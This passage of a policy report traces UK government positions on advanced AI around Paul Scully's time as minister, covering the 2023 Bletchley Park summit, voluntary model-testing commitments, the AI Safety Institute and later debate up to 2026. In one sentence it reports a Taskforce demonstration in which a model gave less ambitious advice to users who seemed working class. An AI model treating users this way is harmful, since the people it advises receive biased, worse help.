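A limit on the largest general-purpose models would probably have left most of the benefits Scully cited intact. A system that maps proteins is narrow AI in Warner's sense, and Warner wanted to leave narrow AI under ordinary regulation. The pause letter likewise covered only models more powerful than GPT-4. Such a limit might have had real drawbacks, but Scully needed to show what they were, and his examples came largely from other systems.

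Disagreement among experts was also a weak reason for doing little, because a government should not assume that a danger is small when experts cannot agree whether it is real. The plan to monitor and adapt depended on having enough time to adapt, but Donelan herself later estimated that the next models would arrive before Parliament could pass a bill.

### Whether the tone changed

The dates of these texts do not fit very well with a change of view from questioning signatures in April to considering licences in July. DSIT published its most sceptical paragraph on 20 June and its strongest warning on 26 June, and it seems unlikely that anyone's view of AI changed much in six days. One MP had asked about conscious machines and another about powerful companies, so officials used different material.

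The government's language did change, though. From 26 June, the answers on advanced AI refer to "guardrails", the summit and "safety and security at the frontier", and the 20 July answer repeats much of this wording. By then Sunak had made AI safety one of his own causes. Licensing large training runs also came up in the answers only because he had raised it.

Scully's speeches changed less. According to Streetguide, he told the Commons on 29 June that AI carried "unique risks", but that "we must always look to the opportunities, too". He had said much the same in May and at the techUK conference.

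### The argument since 2023

The doubt about whether AGI is even theoretically possible is harder to defend now, and it would be odd for a minister to repeat it. The evaluator METR reported in November 2026 that public AI models could complete, about half the time, tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. In the same month, forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. They may be wrong about the date, and DSIT's remark that experts disagreed about timing still holds.

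The government's position changed more slowly than the technology. In a written answer in December 2025, Kanishka Narayan, then a junior minister at DSIT, acknowledged "considerable debate and uncertainty" about AGI and superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, but said that the possibility "must be taken seriously", according to Streetguide. DSIT had been similarly uncertain in June 2023 but had not drawn that conclusion. An exchange in the Lords in January 2026, summarised in Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI* (2026), still treated it as debatable whether superintelligence was achievable.

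In March 2025 Feryal Clark, Labour's AI minister, accused the Conservatives of spending "far too much time talking about doomsday scenarios" and too little on real uses of AI (UKTN, *UK AI minister blasts Tories for tech fear mongering*). Scully had made almost the same complaint while serving in the government she was criticising.

Narayan, by then AI minister, complained on 1 October 2026 of too much "doomerism" in Westminster and wanted a middle ground between that and "boomerism", according to PoliticsHome's *There Is Too Much Westminster 'Doomerism' About Artificial Intelligence, Says AI Minister* (2026). Eleven days later, in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) spoke of crossing "the threshold into the age of super intelligence" and said the government took the warnings extremely seriously and would legislate wherever necessary. Breese (2026) reported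 that month, in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, that ministers had yet to agree how far the rules should go or which risks they should cover. By December the prime minister, Andy Burnham, was warning that AI could develop faster than humans can control it, according to PoliticsHome's *Where Are The Political Dividing Lines Being Drawn On AI?* (2026).

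## The Bletchley Park summit and Scully's last week in office

In June 2023, on the day he met President Biden at the White House, Sunak announced that Britain would host a global summit on AI safety. According to the UK government's *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*, countries, technology companies and researchers would agree measures to evaluate and monitor the most significant risks. On 12 June, Sunak (2023) said in *PM London Tech Week speech* that he wanted Britain to be the "geographical home" of global AI safety regulation. He also announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give the government early or priority access to their models for research.

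The government later chose to hold the summit on 1 and 2 November at Bletchley Park, where British codebreakers worked during the Second World War.

### Who prepared the summit

Sunak appointed Matt Clifford and Jonathan Black as his representatives to negotiate with other governments and the companies. Clifford, Sunak's AI adviser, ran the investment firm Entrepreneur First, and Black was on leave from the civil service. Clifford explained the hurry to MPs on 8 November, in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023). OpenAI had reportedly spent about $60 million training GPT-4, and he expected developers to have spent 10 to 100 times as much on the models they would release in 2024. Neither the government nor the developers could predict what those models would be able to do.

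The Taskforce, a group of researchers and officials inside DSIT with £100 million to spend, did the technical work. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became its chair in June. By September he had recruited an advisory board that included Yoshua Bengio, Clifford and the head of the intelligence agency GCHQ, according to UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023). The Taskforce prepared demonstrations for the summit's discussions. In one, a model gave less ambitious advice when the user's messages suggested that the user was working class.

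On 4 September the government published five objectives for the summit. It wanted countries to reach a shared understanding of the risks of frontier AI and agree how to keep working together. It also wanted to settle what safety measures companies should take, find areas for joint research, including on testing models, and show how safe AI could do good.

Attendance at Bletchley was limited, so the government arranged 24 other events beforehand with partners such as the Royal Society, techUK and the Alan Turing Institute. Ministers attended most of them, according to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023). Participants broadly agreed with the summit's choice of risks but also brought up faked videos, lost jobs and discrimination.

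### Scully's part in it

Scully's clearest act of his own in international AI policy was signing the G7 digital ministers' joint declaration in Japan at the end of April, before Sunak had announced the summit. He told MPs in May, in the debate reprinted by Streetguide, that the ministers had stressed responsible AI and global governance. They also endorsed an action plan to make different countries' tools for trustworthy AI compatible. Scully signed the declaration even though Camrose was already AI minister. It is unclear how much he influenced the text, since officials usually negotiate such declarations before ministers arrive.

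On 29 June Scully presented the summit to the Commons. He said that countries would consider the risks of AI, "including frontier systems", and discuss how to reduce them through coordinated action. He correctly credited the plan to Sunak and added that it built on work at the OECD, the Council of Europe, the G7 and the United Nations.

DSIT also answered several written questions about the summit in his name. One concerned developers' practice of training models on huge quantities of text, images and music, often without the copyright owners' permission. An MP asked whether the secretary of state would discuss this with her foreign counterparts at the summit. According to Streetguide, DSIT replied on 20 July that it was still deciding the agenda. It said that copyright should continue to reward creativity, and cited its strategy against infringement as an example. It did not say whether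 training on unlicensed work infringes copyright, which was largely what the dispute was about.

The objectives published in September did not mention copyright. After the summit the Labour MP Kevin Brennan complained that the government had excluded the creative industries from it. Donelan replied that a two-day summit could not include everybody, that ministers had held separate meetings with the industries, and that the government was working on a code of practice with them and the AI companies.

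Other MPs asked about civil society, meaning charities, campaigners and similar groups. On 25 July DSIT named no consultation with them about the summit and referred instead to its consultation on the AI white paper. On 12 September it said that Donelan had met a cross-section of groups "last week" and was launching formal talks "this week". But the meeting was on 29 August and the launch on 4 September, so officials had evidently drafted the answer about a week before it appeared under Scully's name.

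DSIT's register of meetings with outside organisations gives a better idea of how the ministers divided the work. From July to September Scully had ten entries, none with a stated purpose related to AI. The register for the following three months, DSIT (2024), lists 27 meetings for Camrose "to discuss the AI Safety Summit", with companies including Mistral, xAI and Palantir. Donelan discussed it with OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Scully has no entry with that purpose, though he has three in October for "AI policy".

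However, the labels are not completely reliable. On 18 October Scully met a group of AI companies that included Stability AI, Faculty and Synthesia. This was very probably the meeting that Founders Forum Group's *UK's Top AI Founders Recommend 4 Impactful Actions for Government* (2023) describes, in which founders joined Scully to inform the summit's agenda. Many of the companies on DSIT's list also signed the letter that the founders sent Sunak ten days later. In it, the founders asked the government to buy more AI from British start-ups, open up public datasets, train regulators in AI and support new companies. They acknowledged that AI had risks but suggested little about the extreme ones.

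Scully also spoke at an event in Milton Keynes on 26 October, which the standards body BSI ran with DSIT and the AI Fringe, a series of independent events around the summit. In BSI's *Minister calls for more collaboration to accelerate AI adoption*, he said that standards could help the public to trust AI, and that this trust was crucial to realising its opportunities. On 31 October, the day the government announced £118 million for AI skills, he visited the University of Surrey to see its AI research.

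DSIT's register does not show Scully at any session of the summit. It lists other meetings on both days, with regional technology groups on 1 November and an investment company on 2 November. FCDO Services' *Scaling the summit* puts Sunak and three cabinet ministers at Bletchley, and Scully was not in the cabinet. The register gives no times or places, so he could have attended for part of a day.

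### What governments signed and companies promised

The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed the Bletchley Declaration on 1 November, a statement on the opportunities and risks of frontier AI. The governments agreed that AI should be safe and "human-centric", and pledged to build a shared scientific understanding of its dangers. Clifford told MPs that the declaration was a communiqué, not a treaty, and created no formal obligations.

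The next day the countries agreed to support a report on the state of the science, which Britain had asked Bengio to lead. Clifford cautiously compared it to the work of the IPCC, the United Nations panel that assesses research on climate change. Each country would nominate experts to advise on it. The report was meant to be ready for the next summit, in South Korea six months later.

A smaller group made the agreement on testing. Sunak chaired a session on 2 November for the companies and a group of like-minded governments, while Donelan chaired another for ministers from all the countries, including China. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) names ten countries and the European Union, along with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. Clifford counted nine companies. He said China's absence from the smaller group had always been planned, because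 Chinese and Western AI companies did not serve each other's markets and the testing would involve national security.

He gave two reasons for involving governments in the tests. A private company does not know enough about the most serious biological and cyber threats to check whether its model would help somebody carry them out. And although OpenAI had spent six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it, competition would make it much harder to wait that long next time.

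According to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), the companies agreed to support "appropriate independent evaluation and testing" of their next models. Governments had not asked for the model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that anyone would need to run a copy. Clifford thought it was enough to test a model in the form the public would get. If the company planned to let customers retrain the model for their own purposes, he thought testers should be able to do that too. British officials were still negotiating detailed access agreements with the three companies that had made their promise to Sunak in June.

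All of this was voluntary. Clifford believed the companies had entered the agreement in good faith, but conceded that "in theory, they can renege and walk away from it tomorrow".

Seven companies had also published their safety policies before the summit. Outsiders could then compare what each company said it would do, but publishing the policies did not oblige the companies to keep or follow them.

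The British government could set up the AI Safety Institute without any other country's agreement. The institute was the Taskforce, renamed and given a permanent role testing models and researching their risks. Emran Mian, the senior DSIT official responsible for digital technology, told MPs that it had £100 million for that financial year and the next, and that the government would continue funding it at the same level until the end of the decade, but he would not yet describe it as fully operational.

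Participants also discussed stricter measures but did not adopt them. Several suggested that governments would eventually have to put the voluntary commitments into law. Another proposal was to presume some models dangerous until their developers proved them safe.

### Two statements to Parliament

On 9 November Donelan reported on the summit to the Commons in person, and Scully made a longer written statement. The Commons copy, UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), does not name him, but Camrose repeated the text in the Lords that day and said Scully had made the statement.

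The statement covers the declaration, the testing plan, the institute, Bengio's report and the companies' policies. Its opening slightly overstates support for the testing plan, listing it first among the measures that "an unprecedented range of attendees agreed". The statement specifies only further down that the commitments came from "participating" countries and companies, and it does not mention that China was not among them. A reader could easily conclude that all 28 countries had agreed to the tests.

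It is poor evidence of Scully's own thinking. Long passages match the chair's summary of the summit almost word for word. The minister also writes of being "pleased to announce" an £80 million programme to develop AI in Africa with Canada, the United States and other partners. That sounds more like Donelan, who had helped to host the summit, than Scully.

In the Commons, Labour's Matt Rodda welcomed the institute but asked Donelan what would compel a new company with advanced models to join the testing scheme, and what would happen if an existing member stopped cooperating. Rodda said that Sunak had warned that terrorists might use AI to build weapons, yet ministers had included a bill on London's pedicabs in their legislative programme and none on frontier AI.

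According to Parallel Parliament, Donelan answered that a bill would take about a year and that new models were due within six months.

Her point about timing was a good reason to begin with a voluntary agreement, which could cover models that a bill would have missed, but it did not justify going without a bill. More models would follow, and ministers could have drafted the legislation while the institute got to work. Parliament could have required access for testing without understanding every risk. It would have had to decide which developers to include, which is difficult but much narrower than defining a safe model. Donelan never said what the government would do if a company refused. Later in the same session she told another MP, "I can assure this House that there will be pre-deployment testing", but a voluntary agreement did not allow her to guarantee that.

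### The dismissal

Sunak dismissed Scully from both his posts four days later, on 13 November. "Had better days at work," Scully wrote on X, according to UKTN's *Minister for Tech and the Digital Economy Paul Scully sacked*. He had waited for three buses that morning and then got "the Spanish Archer", a British pun on getting the elbow ("El Bow"), or being sacked. Neither UKTN nor Carter, in *Tech and Digital Economy Minister Sacked In Cabinet Reshuffle*, reported a reason. Carter quotes another post in which Scully said the best thing he would ever do in politics was starting the statutory inquiry into the Horizon scandal. Faulty Post Office software had led to the wrongful prosecution of hundreds of people who ran post offices.

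DSIT's register lists two meetings for him that day, with the Crown Estate and with the developers of Battersea Power Station. DSIT also published an answer in his name, reprinted by Streetguide, about new uses for AI in public services. Its examples included up to £2 million for AI tools for teachers, a Royal Navy virtual recruiter, and a health department project that looked for signs of mental distress in public social media posts and directed people to an NHS-endorsed service. DSIT did not explain how the project would protect the privacy of the people whose posts it examined.

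Saqib Bhatti, a Conservative vice-chairman, took over the technology post. When South Korea and Britain held the next summit in May 2024, Bhatti made the oral statement to the Commons, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Donelan had made the statement after Bletchley herself.

### The institute and the testing promise in 2026

The institute, now called the AI Security Institute, survived two changes of prime minister and the abolition of DSIT. Rodda's question about the testing promise remains open, because Britain probably still has no law requiring developers to submit models or keep cooperating.

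The lack of such a law matters more now than it did in November 2023, because models have become far more capable. Clifford told MPs at the time that existing models posed a relatively low risk, and that it was an open question whether anybody could use one to carry out a large cyber-attack.
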